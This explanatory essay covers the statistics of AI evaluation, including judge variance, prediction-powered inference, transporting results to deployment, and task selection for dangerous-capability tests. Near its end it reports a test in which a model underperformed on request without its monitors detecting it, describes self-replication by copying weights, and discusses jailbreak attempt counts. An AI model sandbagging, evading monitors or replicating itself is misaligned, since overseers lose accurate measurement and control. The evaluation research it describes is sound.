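| Judges' disagreements about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to the wording of the grading prompt | 12.4% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |

The judges therefore account for about 73% of the variance. In MMLU, by contrast, a multiple-choice knowledge test that has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%.

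These shares depend on each study's design. With more questions, the share due to questions would fall, while the error from using only three judges would stay the same. The shares also depend on which variations the researcher allows. Messing excluded one MMLU prompt that led to many cut-off responses because it did not tell the models to answer with a letter. If those responses had counted as wrong answers, the share due to prompts would have been 70%.

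More data cannot correct for an unusual judge. Messing took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses, and had AI judges score the same contests. With one judge, one prompt and 100 contests, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000 contests, the intervals were narrower and only 78% of them contained it.

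Many published error bars account for even less. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, calculates its intervals from repeated runs of those tasks, so they describe benchmark accuracy. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI calculates its intervals by resampling attempts at each problem, and acknowledges that they can be too narrow.

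### The missing sampling frame

All of these intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the questions are random draws from the superpopulation. A psychology tutorial, *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, presents this as a fact, calling the stimuli "only a random sample of the stimuli we could have presented". But benchmark designers write questions, collect them from exams or websites, and filter them, without a list of possible questions to draw from. GPQA-Diamond includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater, so for this benchmark "similar questions" means, in part, questions that were difficult for models now several years old.

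The 5.6-point margin therefore describes how much a score would vary if the same people wrote another 198 questions by the same procedure. It leaves out coverage error, which arises if the questions this procedure yields differ from those the claim is about. Suppose the model would correctly answer only 65% of the science questions its users ask. The interval from 74.4% to 85.6% excludes that figure, and adding questions from the same writers would not correct the error. Messing acknowledges the same limit, noting that estimates from a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech can be precise but are incomplete.

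The interval can also be too wide or too narrow for the questions that the procedure would yield. Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers, who pointed out that experimenters often deliberately match words across conditions instead of drawing them independently, which reduces the variation that Clark was worried about. Scores on a benchmark with a fixed number of questions per topic may likewise vary less from one version to another than the simple formula implies, which would make the interval too wide. Hidden dependence between questions has the opposite effect. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found evidence of such dependence. If models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together, a formula that treats those questions as independent gives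 too narrow an interval.

There is still a good case for using a hypothetical superpopulation. Evaluators nearly always want to draw conclusions beyond the specific questions in a benchmark, and an interval that ignores question selection treats that source of error as zero. If one model's lead over another could easily disappear with new questions from the same writers, that lead is weak evidence about which model will do better for users. The interval for generalized accuracy can therefore serve as a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

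An evaluator who reports generalized accuracy has to describe how the questions were produced in enough detail for another team to produce more of them, and has to identify any questions that came in groups. The questions must also be as new to the model as others from the same source would be, because a model that trained on the 198 questions will probably do better on them than on the rest of the superpopulation. The claim can cover only questions from that source, as in the IBIB protocol for enterprise AI. Extending it to other questions requires separate evidence that they are similar.

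### The evaluation set as the whole population

Evaluators can avoid assuming a superpopulation by treating the evaluation set as the entire target population. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, consider this natural because evaluators often construct the set in advance. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* takes the same approach. Sampling error then arises only if the evaluator grades just some of the units. If the evaluator selects those units at random, the confidence interval is valid without assumptions about where the questions came from.

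Grading only a sample saves money, and cheap predictions can make that sample more informative. In prediction-powered inference, an automatic judge scores every unit and people grade a random sample. If every unit has the same chance of selection, the estimate is:

estimate = mean prediction over the whole set + mean of (human grade − prediction) over the sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 conversations. People grade a random 200 of them, failing 12 that the judge passed and passing 4 that it failed. The correction is (4 − 12) / 200, or −4 points, so the estimated pass rate is 86%. Its margin of error is 3.9 points. With human grades alone, a pass rate of 86% in the same sample would have a margin of 4.8 points. The corrected estimate is more precise because the judge's errors vary less than the human grades. Survey statisticians already had this method, which they call the difference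 estimator.

Poor predictions can make the estimate worse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* tests the method on the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 across 34 types of task, with about 27 sampled questions per type. The typical error was 8.2 points without predictions. It fell to 7.4 when the prediction was the share of earlier models that had answered the question correctly, but rose to about 10.5 when the prediction was a single earlier model's answer. A related survey method, the generalized regression estimator, adjusts how much weight the predictions receive and avoided this increase.

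Prediction-powered inference also depends on random selection. It would not correct the bias in the paper's PRISM simulation, where the sample contained too many rejected responses and the 95% intervals missed the true average far too often. Users rated the responses they chose 81.7 out of 100 on average and the others 54.1, but the automatic judge's average scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The judge's average error therefore depends on the mix of chosen and rejected responses, and a sample with too many rejected responses gives the wrong correction.

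Such an interval applies only to the evaluation set. This matters less when the set is a record of real use. Pinterest, for example, uses daily random samples to estimate how much of the content on its service breaks its rules, and it has good reason to care about each day's traffic. Evaluators rarely have such a reason to care about 198 particular science questions.

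## When a result carries over to another population

The confidence intervals in the previous section apply to a fixed set of questions, or to further questions from the same source. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how it will handle other requests, from other people, in other conditions. The theory of external validity, which deals with whether results carry over to such cases, comes mainly from education research, medicine and the social sciences, where people regularly have to decide whether a programme that worked in one place is worth paying for in another.

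### What can differ between a study and its target

In a 1963 guide to experiments in education, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes to. In 1982 the psychologist Lee Cronbach organized much the same list as units, treatments, observations and settings. In an uplift study, the units are the participants, the treatment is access to a particular model with particular tools, the observations are the graders' scores, and the setting might be a supervised session of a few hours. Cronbach distinguished the conditions a study's designers meant to represent from those in which someone later wants to use the result. He thought decision-makers usually cared about the conditions of later use.

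In their 2002 textbook, Shadish, Cook and Campbell add that the problem also arises within a study. A study of novices and experts may find an average benefit even though the novices gained nothing. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) extend the list to include time and the mechanism that produces the effect. Egami and Hartman (2023) treat populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts as four kinds of external validity, each of which needs its own defence. For example, a trial might recruit the right mix of people but score them on a written plan when the concern is whether they could carry it out. Egami and Hartman also distinguish predicting the size of an effect elsewhere from predicting only its direction, which requires weaker assumptions.

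*Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention* (2025) uses "generalizability" for applying a result to the population that the sample came from and "transportability" for applying it to any other population. In these terms, applying a result from 198 science questions to more questions by the same writers is generalization, and applying it to the questions that users ask is transport.

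Randomly assigning who gets the model makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it does not ensure that the result carries over to another population. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) explains that estimating an effect in a whole population requires random sampling, whereas clinical trials enrol whichever eligible patients arrive.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, or things that could go wrong. Listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating the assumptions behind a conclusion invites criticism of them, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." An evaluation report does this when it ends with a paragraph of limitations but still draws conclusions about deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to specify the assumptions that, if true, would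 justify carrying a result over.

### Reweighting to the target's mix

Their simplest case is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect there may differ. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, a researcher can average the age-specific results over New York's mix of ages. With "strata" for groups of similar units, the transport formula is:

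target result = sum, over strata, of (stratum's share of the target population × result in that stratum)

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 900 coding requests and 100 medical ones. It fails on 2% of the coding requests and 10% of the medical ones, so its overall failure rate in the test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. In deployment, 60% of requests are about coding and 40% about medicine. If the model fails at the same rate on each kind of request as it did in the test, its overall failure rate in deployment is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, nearly twice the rate in the test.

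Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because the 100 medical requests now carry 40% of the weight. The 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. It would have been 1.4 points if the evaluator had tested 600 coding requests and 400 medical ones.

The calculation requires the result within each stratum to be the same in both populations (invariance) and the test to have included every stratum that occurs in the target (overlap).

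Invariance can fail even when the strata have the same names in the test and in deployment. The medical questions in the test might come from licensing exams, while users describe their own symptoms and leave out things a doctor would ask about. If the model fails on 20% of users' medical requests, its true overall failure rate is 9.2%, and the test data don't show this.

Whether to reweight also depends on why the mix of strata differs. Pearl and Bareinboim give a variant in which the researchers have no record of age and use language proficiency as a stand-in, although proficiency itself doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If the two cities have the same mix of ages but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles average is already correct for New York, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong.

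The length of a request could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Suppose a model fails on 2% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and the test contains equal numbers of each, but nobody has recorded difficulty. If 20% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones are long, the model fails on 8.4% of long requests and 3.6% of short ones, or 6% overall. In deployment, 65% of requests are long instead of 50%, so reweighting by length gives 0.65 × 8.4% + 0.35 × 3.6% = 6.7%. The true rate is 8% if there are more long requests because users ask harder things (75% of requests are hard), but still 6% if difficulty is unchanged and users just write more. The share of long requests is the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell from length alone which has happened.

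Sometimes the treatment itself affects which stratum a person falls into. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a biological marker through which a drug affects a disease. The correct weights are then the proportions of people in the target population who would have each marker level after taking the drug. Conversation length is a similar variable because it depends partly on the model's answers. An evaluator who reweights by conversation length needs the lengths that will occur with the new model, which may differ from those in the old model's logs.

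For harder cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causal relations between the variables and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. They assume that the mechanism of each unmarked variable is the same in both. If a researcher has to mark every variable, the study doesn't help, and the researcher must start again in the target population.

### Strata that nobody tested

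Now suppose that a fifth of deployment is agent work, in which the model uses tools to carry out long tasks, and that the test included none. The other four-fifths splits 60/40 as before and adds 0.8 × 5.2%, or about 4.2 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. Agent work adds anywhere from 0 points, if the model never fails at it, to 20, if it always fails. From these data we can conclude only that the overall rate is between about 4.2% and 24.2%.

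This is coverage error again, and more coding and medical tests would not fix it. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to test agent work or use outside evidence about it. For instance, a good argument that agent work fails no more than 20% of the time would lower the upper limit to 8.2%.

Past decisions often create gaps in overlap. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that employers mostly observe the job performance of the people they hired. If a hiring model predicts well for past employees, that is therefore weak evidence that it will predict well for the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject.

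Engineers of automated vehicles formally define the conditions a claim covers as an operational design domain: the places, roads, weather and traffic in which a vehicle is meant to operate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, regard this domain as part of any safety claim. They discuss a comparison of crash rates over 7.14 million Waymo miles with no human driver. The comparison supports conclusions about matching conditions, but conclusions about other conditions need more evidence. A general-purpose AI model accepts almost any request, so its domain is much harder to define.

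Evaluators also face a trade-off between invariance and overlap. Splitting "medical" into exam questions, symptom descriptions and questions about drug interactions makes it more plausible that each group's failure rate is the same in the test as in deployment. But the test will have few examples of some groups and none of others.

### Ten energy trials and the next 101

To measure how well results carry over, researchers need trials of the same treatment in many places, and such sets of trials are rare. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses one. Opower, an American company, worked with utilities to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving. By February 2013 it had run the programme in 111 randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

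The first ten trials seemed a good basis for prediction. They included 508,000 households around the country, and the letters were much the same everywhere. Allcott used them to predict the average saving in the next 101 trials, adjusting for household characteristics in two ways:

| | Average saving in electricity use |
|---|---|
| First ten trials, measured | 1.67% |
| Later trials, predicted by reweighting households | 1.66% |
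| Later trials, predicted by a linear model | 1.92% |
| Later trials, measured | 1.26% |

Both predictions exceeded the actual savings by far more than chance could explain. In a national programme, the errors would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The linear adjustment was worse than no adjustment. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, and in the early trials such homes had saved about one percentage point more, so the model predicted larger savings. The predictions for individual sites did not correlate with the results.

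The early sites were unusual. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly to the letters. For-profit utilities tended to join later, and their customers responded less. Many utilities also deliberately began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and then expanded to others. The differences between early and late utilities were mostly unplanned. Opower had approached 50 to 100 utilities to get its first ten, and neither side knew where the letters would work best. The utility characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect between earlier and later sites.

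Allcott describes a similar problem in medicine. Two trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials had good results, use of the operation nearly doubled, and a later study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. An AI developer that tests a product with the first companies to volunteer should expect some selection of this kind.

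A result from one site carries over to another only if the effect is the same at both after adjusting for measured differences. With many sites, the remaining differences only need to average out, as they would in a random sample of sites. Adding more sites that volunteer does not guarantee this. In Allcott's data, randomly drawn sites predicted the average effect across all 111 sites better than the same number of early adopters did. Adjusting for site characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

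Randomized trials are still worth running. Simple before-and-after comparisons at the first ten sites would have given a saving of 2.9% instead of 1.67%, a larger error than the one from applying the trial results to the later sites.

Allcott's invariance condition applies only to the effect of the letters, which is the difference in electricity use between households that received them and households that did not. Electricity use itself can vary from place to place. An uplift study has the same advantage over a failure rate, because its result can carry over to people with different starting skills if the model improves their performance by the same amount.

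Researchers can sometimes test part of the invariance assumption. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?* (2025) reviews studies that used transport methods, including one that compared deaths in the control arm of a bowel-cancer trial with deaths among similar patients in routine care. A difference would mean that the researchers had failed to account for something. An AI developer could similarly check a model already in use by comparing its reweighted test results with its actual record. But the check can be uninformative. In the Opower trials, differences in untreated households' electricity use came largely from the weather, while the effect of the letters varied for many other reasons.

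### Knowing why an effect occurs

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that we cannot carry a result over to another population without knowing what produces it. A treatment works only when certain other conditions, which they call support factors, are present. For example, paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve the children's health where there is no working clinic. The average effect in a trial therefore depends on the mix of support factors among its participants, and that mix may differ elsewhere.

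Reweighting deals with this only if the researcher has measured all the support factors that matter and the same causal structure operates in both places. Randomized trials are appealing largely because they give a fair comparison without such knowledge, but Deaton and Cartwright argue that this advantage disappears as soon as someone applies the result elsewhere. Repeated success doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over, either. They cite Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that the farmer fed every morning, and which therefore expected food on the morning he killed it.

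Suppose a coding agent works by running a project's automated tests and fixing whatever fails. The tests are then a support factor, and the agent may do very well on a benchmark where every project has them but much worse for users whose projects have none. Someone who knew how the agent worked could predict this drop, but reweighting the benchmark by programming language or project size would not reveal it.

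Pearl and Bareinboim had already accepted much of this in 2014. They wrote that transporting a result requires knowing the processes that make the two populations differ, and that statistics on the populations cannot replace this knowledge, as the language-proficiency example shows. They see this as a reason to state the assumptions formally. The diagram then shows which variables to measure. Sometimes it also shows that the result needs no adjustment, or that no adjustment will work. *When randomization is not enough* (2026), a paper on conflicting trials of beta-blockers (a class of heart drug), treats the two positions as compatible. On its account, a drug has a stable capacity to act on the body, and the patients and health system around it determine whether that capacity produces a benefit.

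How often researchers know enough to fill in the diagram remains in dispute. Opower is a discouraging case, since ten large trials and detailed household data did not even predict whether later effects would be larger or smaller. Deaton and Cartwright allow one exception: the average effect carries over without any account of mechanisms if the trial's participants are a random sample of the target population and people's outcomes do not influence one another. Evaluators cannot rely on this exception for an unreleased model, because they cannot draw a random sample of the target population.

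### Correcting human ratings of AI systems

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply transport to human ratings of AI responses. They estimate the average rating a target population would give, correcting for two problems: the raters and conversations in an evaluation may differ from those in deployment, and some raters drop out, for example because they do not want to read disturbing content.

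Their method starts with an AI judge that rates each response while playing the part of a person with a given age, background and so on. These "persona" ratings, together with the characteristics of the rater and the conversation, go into a statistical model that predicts human ratings. The estimate is:

estimate = mean predicted rating in the target + mean of weight × (human rating − predicted rating) in the evaluation data

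This method is prediction-powered inference, described in the previous section, with weights added. A rating gets more weight when its combination of rater and conversation is more common in the target population than in the evaluation, and when raters often drop out for that combination. Missing ratings get zero weight.

In the coding and medical example, suppose the predicted failure rates are 2% for coding, which is right, and 5% for medicine, which is half the true rate. With the 60/40 deployment mix, the predictions alone give 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%. Medical requests are 10% of the test and 40% of deployment, so they have a weight of 4. The weighted correction is 0.1 × 4 × 5 = 2 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 5.2%. Without weights, the correction would be 0.5 points and the estimate 3.7%. If the predictions had been right for both kinds of request, the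 correction would have averaged zero with any weights. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

Guerdan and colleagues tested it on three datasets, all at least partly artificial. The first was fully synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 standing in for human ones. The evaluation data came from users whom the organisers had asked to discuss controversial topics, and the target was conversations without such guidance. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 human ratings of how harmful the responses were. Each conversation in the evaluation data involved one kind of harm, while those in the target involved several. In the PRISM and DICES tests, the researchers also varied the mix of raters and removed some ratings to simulate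 drop-out. They made most of the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings the method was supposed to predict.

The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the target population's true average, averaged over the experimental conditions. PPI++ and RePPI are existing forms of prediction-powered inference that assume no shift between the two populations.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
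|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The intervals from the older methods missed the target value far more often than they should have, but their estimates were not always far off. On PRISM, the plain average missed the target by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.5 for the best doubly robust version. The gap between the two doubly robust versions on DICES suggests that good weights are hard to estimate from text, which the method must first compress into 15 numbers per exchange.

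The method still requires invariance, meaning that a given kind of rater judges a given kind of conversation the same way in both populations, and overlap, meaning that every such combination in the target population could also appear in the evaluation data. Every kind of rater must also have some chance of finishing, and drop-out must be unrelated to the rating once the model has accounted for the recorded characteristics. If people abandon the task because they find a response especially harmful, and the recorded characteristics do not capture this, the estimate will be wrong. Guerdan and colleagues leave the effects of violating these assumptions to future work.

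The evaluator also needs a sample of conversations from the target population, which can be unrated. A company can supply such a sample for a product already in use, but not for an unreleased model.

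## How dangerous-capability evaluations choose their tasks

The transport methods in the previous section need some description of the target population, such as a sample of real requests. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon have no such description. Serious attempts are rare, the people behind them hide, and the attempts that matter most would use an unreleased model. Evaluators therefore start from an account of how the harm could happen and choose tasks to fit it.

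### From a threat to a set of tasks

The details differ between developers, but the procedure usually has six steps:

1. The evaluators describe a threat model: who might cause which harm with the AI model's help.
2. They set out the pathway to that harm, meaning the steps that the attacker (or the AI model itself) would have to complete.
3. They look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today because they take rare skill, a lot of time or a lot of money.
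4. They write or collect proxy tasks, which call on the skills needed at a bottleneck but are safe to run and easy to score.
5. They elicit the model's best performance on these tasks.
6. They compare the results with a threshold, a level of capability at which the developer plans to add safeguards or restrict the release.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind chose tasks for its cyberattack evaluation. The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and added two databases of other cyber incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, based on how often each type occurs, how much damage it does and how much AI could help with it. To find the bottlenecks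 in each type, they studied records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks.

The proxy tasks were 50 challenges from the private library of the company Pattern Labs, so they were unlikely to be in the training data of the model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each challenge, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a simulated computer system, using at most 30 commands. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that this model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

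For biology, the thresholds concern the people a model could help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), which reports on the models' tests and safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

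Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test as one proxy for the CB-1 threat model when it tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The test's questions cover practical problems in virology experiments, which call for know-how that written instructions often leave out. A question set is quick and safe to run, but answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic also had experts probe the model and ran two uplift trials.

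Autonomy evaluations often concern replication, in which a model creates and maintains copies of itself without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides replication into two steps. The model would have to copy its own weights (the numbers that define a trained model) to an outside server, then cope with its new environment. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests many component tasks separately instead of having a model attempt the whole process. Its results suggested that the models of the time fell short of what replication would require.

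### What one success establishes

Evaluators select purposively at every step, from the threat to the tasks. Whether this matters depends on which of the three kinds of claim from the first section they want to make.

How evaluators chose a task does not matter for an existence claim. Gemini's one success on a hard challenge proves that it could solve a challenge of that difficulty. But the proof covers only the challenge, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that such exercises are simpler than real attacks, which may involve a whole company's network instead of a single target. To claim that a model could carry out an attack, an evaluator also has to argue that a model able to do the proxy task could do the rest of the attack.

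Success on every component would not show whether a model can complete the whole replication task, either. Suppose that replication takes five steps and that a model succeeds at each half of the time, independently. If one failure ends the attempt, the model completes all five steps about 3% of the time. If it can notice its failures and try each step up to ten times, it completes them more than 99% of the time. A score of 50% on every component is compatible with both results.

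### Why the scores are not rates

Gemini solved 22% of the 50 challenges. That score depends on how many challenges of each difficulty the evaluators included, so it is not an estimate of how often Gemini would succeed at tasks outside the evaluation. If they had included 28 easy challenges and 8 medium ones, instead of 8 easy and 28 medium, the same success rates at each level would have given an overall score of about 36%.

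Rodriguez and colleagues also weight attack techniques by how common they are in real incidents. This resembles the reweighting in the previous section, but the weights describe the wrong population. Their archive of AI misuse covers the use of Gemini by hacking groups that Google knew about. It omits attackers Google did not notice and those who used other companies' models, and nobody knows how likely any attempt was to enter the archive. A more capable model may also attract different attackers or make different techniques worthwhile.

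Evaluators can still use the archive of real attempts to find gaps in a task set, although they can't use it to determine how much weight the missing tasks deserve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations had concentrated on breaking into systems and neglected other phases in which attackers were trying to use AI, such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection.

### What it takes to rule a harm out

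The main purpose of these evaluations is often to show that a model is not dangerous enough to need further safeguards. For that, the evaluator has to establish three things:

- Every route to the harm passes through at least one step that the evaluation tested.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail to give enough help with the real step.
- The tested configuration is at least as strong as any that a user could put together.

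A dangerous-capability evaluation needs to cover every route to a harm rather than a representative sample of tasks. If a harm has only one route, and that route has a step nobody can avoid, testing that step is enough. But an attacker may be able to enter a company's network either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking an employee, and a model that fails every test of exploiting flaws might still write very good deceptive emails. Rodriguez and colleagues included phishing among their seven attack types, but the four groups of skills in their results do not include persuading a person.

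Evaluators can also miss a route because nobody has used it, which is undercoverage of routes. Records of past attacks show which steps took human attackers a lot of resources, but they omit attacks that would have taken too many resources to try. An AI model could make some of those attacks practical. A harm can also grow without any new capability. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Testing whether a model can solve a hard problem does not measure those effects.

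The second condition calls for easy proxies. If a model cannot answer questions about a laboratory problem, it probably cannot guide someone through fixing it. Failure on an easy question is therefore good evidence against the threat, but success is weak evidence for it, because the real step is harder. An evaluator who wants to prove that a danger exists needs a proxy at least as hard as the real step, so the same task can rarely serve both purposes.

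Some proxies that look easy are in one respect harder than the real task. Gemini worked alone on the cyber challenges, whereas a real attacker could correct its mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini often made simple errors in formatting its commands, which a moderately skilled person might have fixed. One reason to run experiments with people is that a person and a model together may succeed where the model alone fails.

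Once models improve enough to pass the easy proxies, evaluators can no longer use those tasks as evidence against a threat, but they don't yet have proof of one. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

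### Elicitation as a search for a maximum

The ruling-out argument is about the best configuration of the model that anyone will find. Evaluators can only report the best one they tried:

best result among the tested configurations ≤ best result among all possible configurations

An evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Testing a random sample of configurations would be a poor way to tighten this bound, because the sample can estimate average performance well and still miss a rare configuration that produces the maximum. If one configuration in 1,000 makes the model succeed, 100 random tries would miss it about 90% of the time, but a community of users who tried 10,000 would find about ten that work. Evaluators instead search deliberately and build on whatever works. They may stop when further effort no longer raises the score, but a plateau could also mean that they have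 run out of ideas, and no confidence interval measures how far the score is below the true maximum.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried two sets of software for connecting Gemini to its tools, but kept the model's default settings and the limit of 30 commands. The 39 unsolved challenges are evidence about Gemini's performance within that limit. An attacker could allow 300 commands, or fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

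The number of attempts matters particularly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra passes for a given number of attacks only if it withstands all of them.

Evaluators can also test configurations that the public will not have. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general release, has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also has "helpful-only" versions of its models with no safeguards. A dangerous result from a helpful-only version shows what the underlying model can do. Whether the public can get the same help depends on how well the safeguards work, which needs a separate test. A reassuring result from a helpful-only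 version is stronger evidence than one from Fable, because Fable may refuse tasks that it is able to do.

Searching over prompts and tools to find a model's maximum ability assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI found that Astra could perform below its ability on a test, when instructed to, without its monitors detecting it. Those tests were adversarial by design and do not show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But if a model did, a more thorough search might not reveal its real maximum.

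If users later find a better configuration, an evaluation's finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability may no longer hold, though its record of the tasks the model solved remains valid. A model that failed every test can become dangerous without any change to its weights, and once someone publishes the method, every other user has it too. The developer can repeat the tests with the new method, strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, but the last two are of little use if the weights are public. A claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore state how much effort went into finding a configuration that would reveal it, and should be reviewed whenever methods improve.

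### Oversampling severe cases

Many safety tests that use real conversations also select them purposively, which makes sense when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 could lead to serious harm. A random sample of 2,000 requests would have about an 82% chance of containing none of them, and the evaluator would spend almost all their effort on requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. If the evaluator instead tests 1,000 dangerous requests and the model mishandles 5% of them, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The evaluator is then estimating the failure rate among dangerous requests, which is arguably more important than the failure rate in all use.

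Evaluators can still estimate the overall rate with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator if they know each request's chance of selection, which they don't when they choose hard cases by judgement. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in its Astra system card around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, using conversations "representative of challenging examples from production data". It warns that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

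Building a test set from an old model's failures also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 1% of conversations, but in unrelated ones. On a test set of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, although the two are equally safe in use. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this bias in its fixed set of jailbreaks, which AI attackers had designed to work on earlier GPT models, and describes those models' lower scores as expected. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. Those prompts test whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but they don't remove the older models' disadvantage.

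### What system cards disclose about their tasks

The September 2026 cards describe where some of their tasks come from, and these sources represent quite different populations. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks come from real use, so their population is roughly the conversations that earlier models handled badly. The description doesn't give the probability that any one conversation entered the set, so a reader cannot convert the score into a rate for ChatGPT. The jailbreak prompts come from a process that can produce as many as OpenAI wants. They represent the attacks this process generates, which may or may not resemble what human attackers try.

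Anthropic groups its automated biology tests by threat model, so readers can see what each test is for. The tests represent obstacles in a pathway, and the relevant population is a group of people, such as those with a basic technical background. Anthropic also states which configuration each section of its card evaluates.

One result in Anthropic's card shows how interpretation can depend on the choice of population. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people. Simulated people might be easier or harder to influence than real ones, and we can't determine which from the score alone. A low score on the same test would have had the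 same weakness, so an evaluator who would accept a low score as reassuring should explain why a high score is not a reason for concern.

### The EU's definition of external validity

European regulators have written some of these ideas into a code for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts prepared it, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Enforcement of the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

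The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires evaluations to have external validity. Under its definition, results must be calibrated well enough to be "used as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The code suggests developers could show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world.

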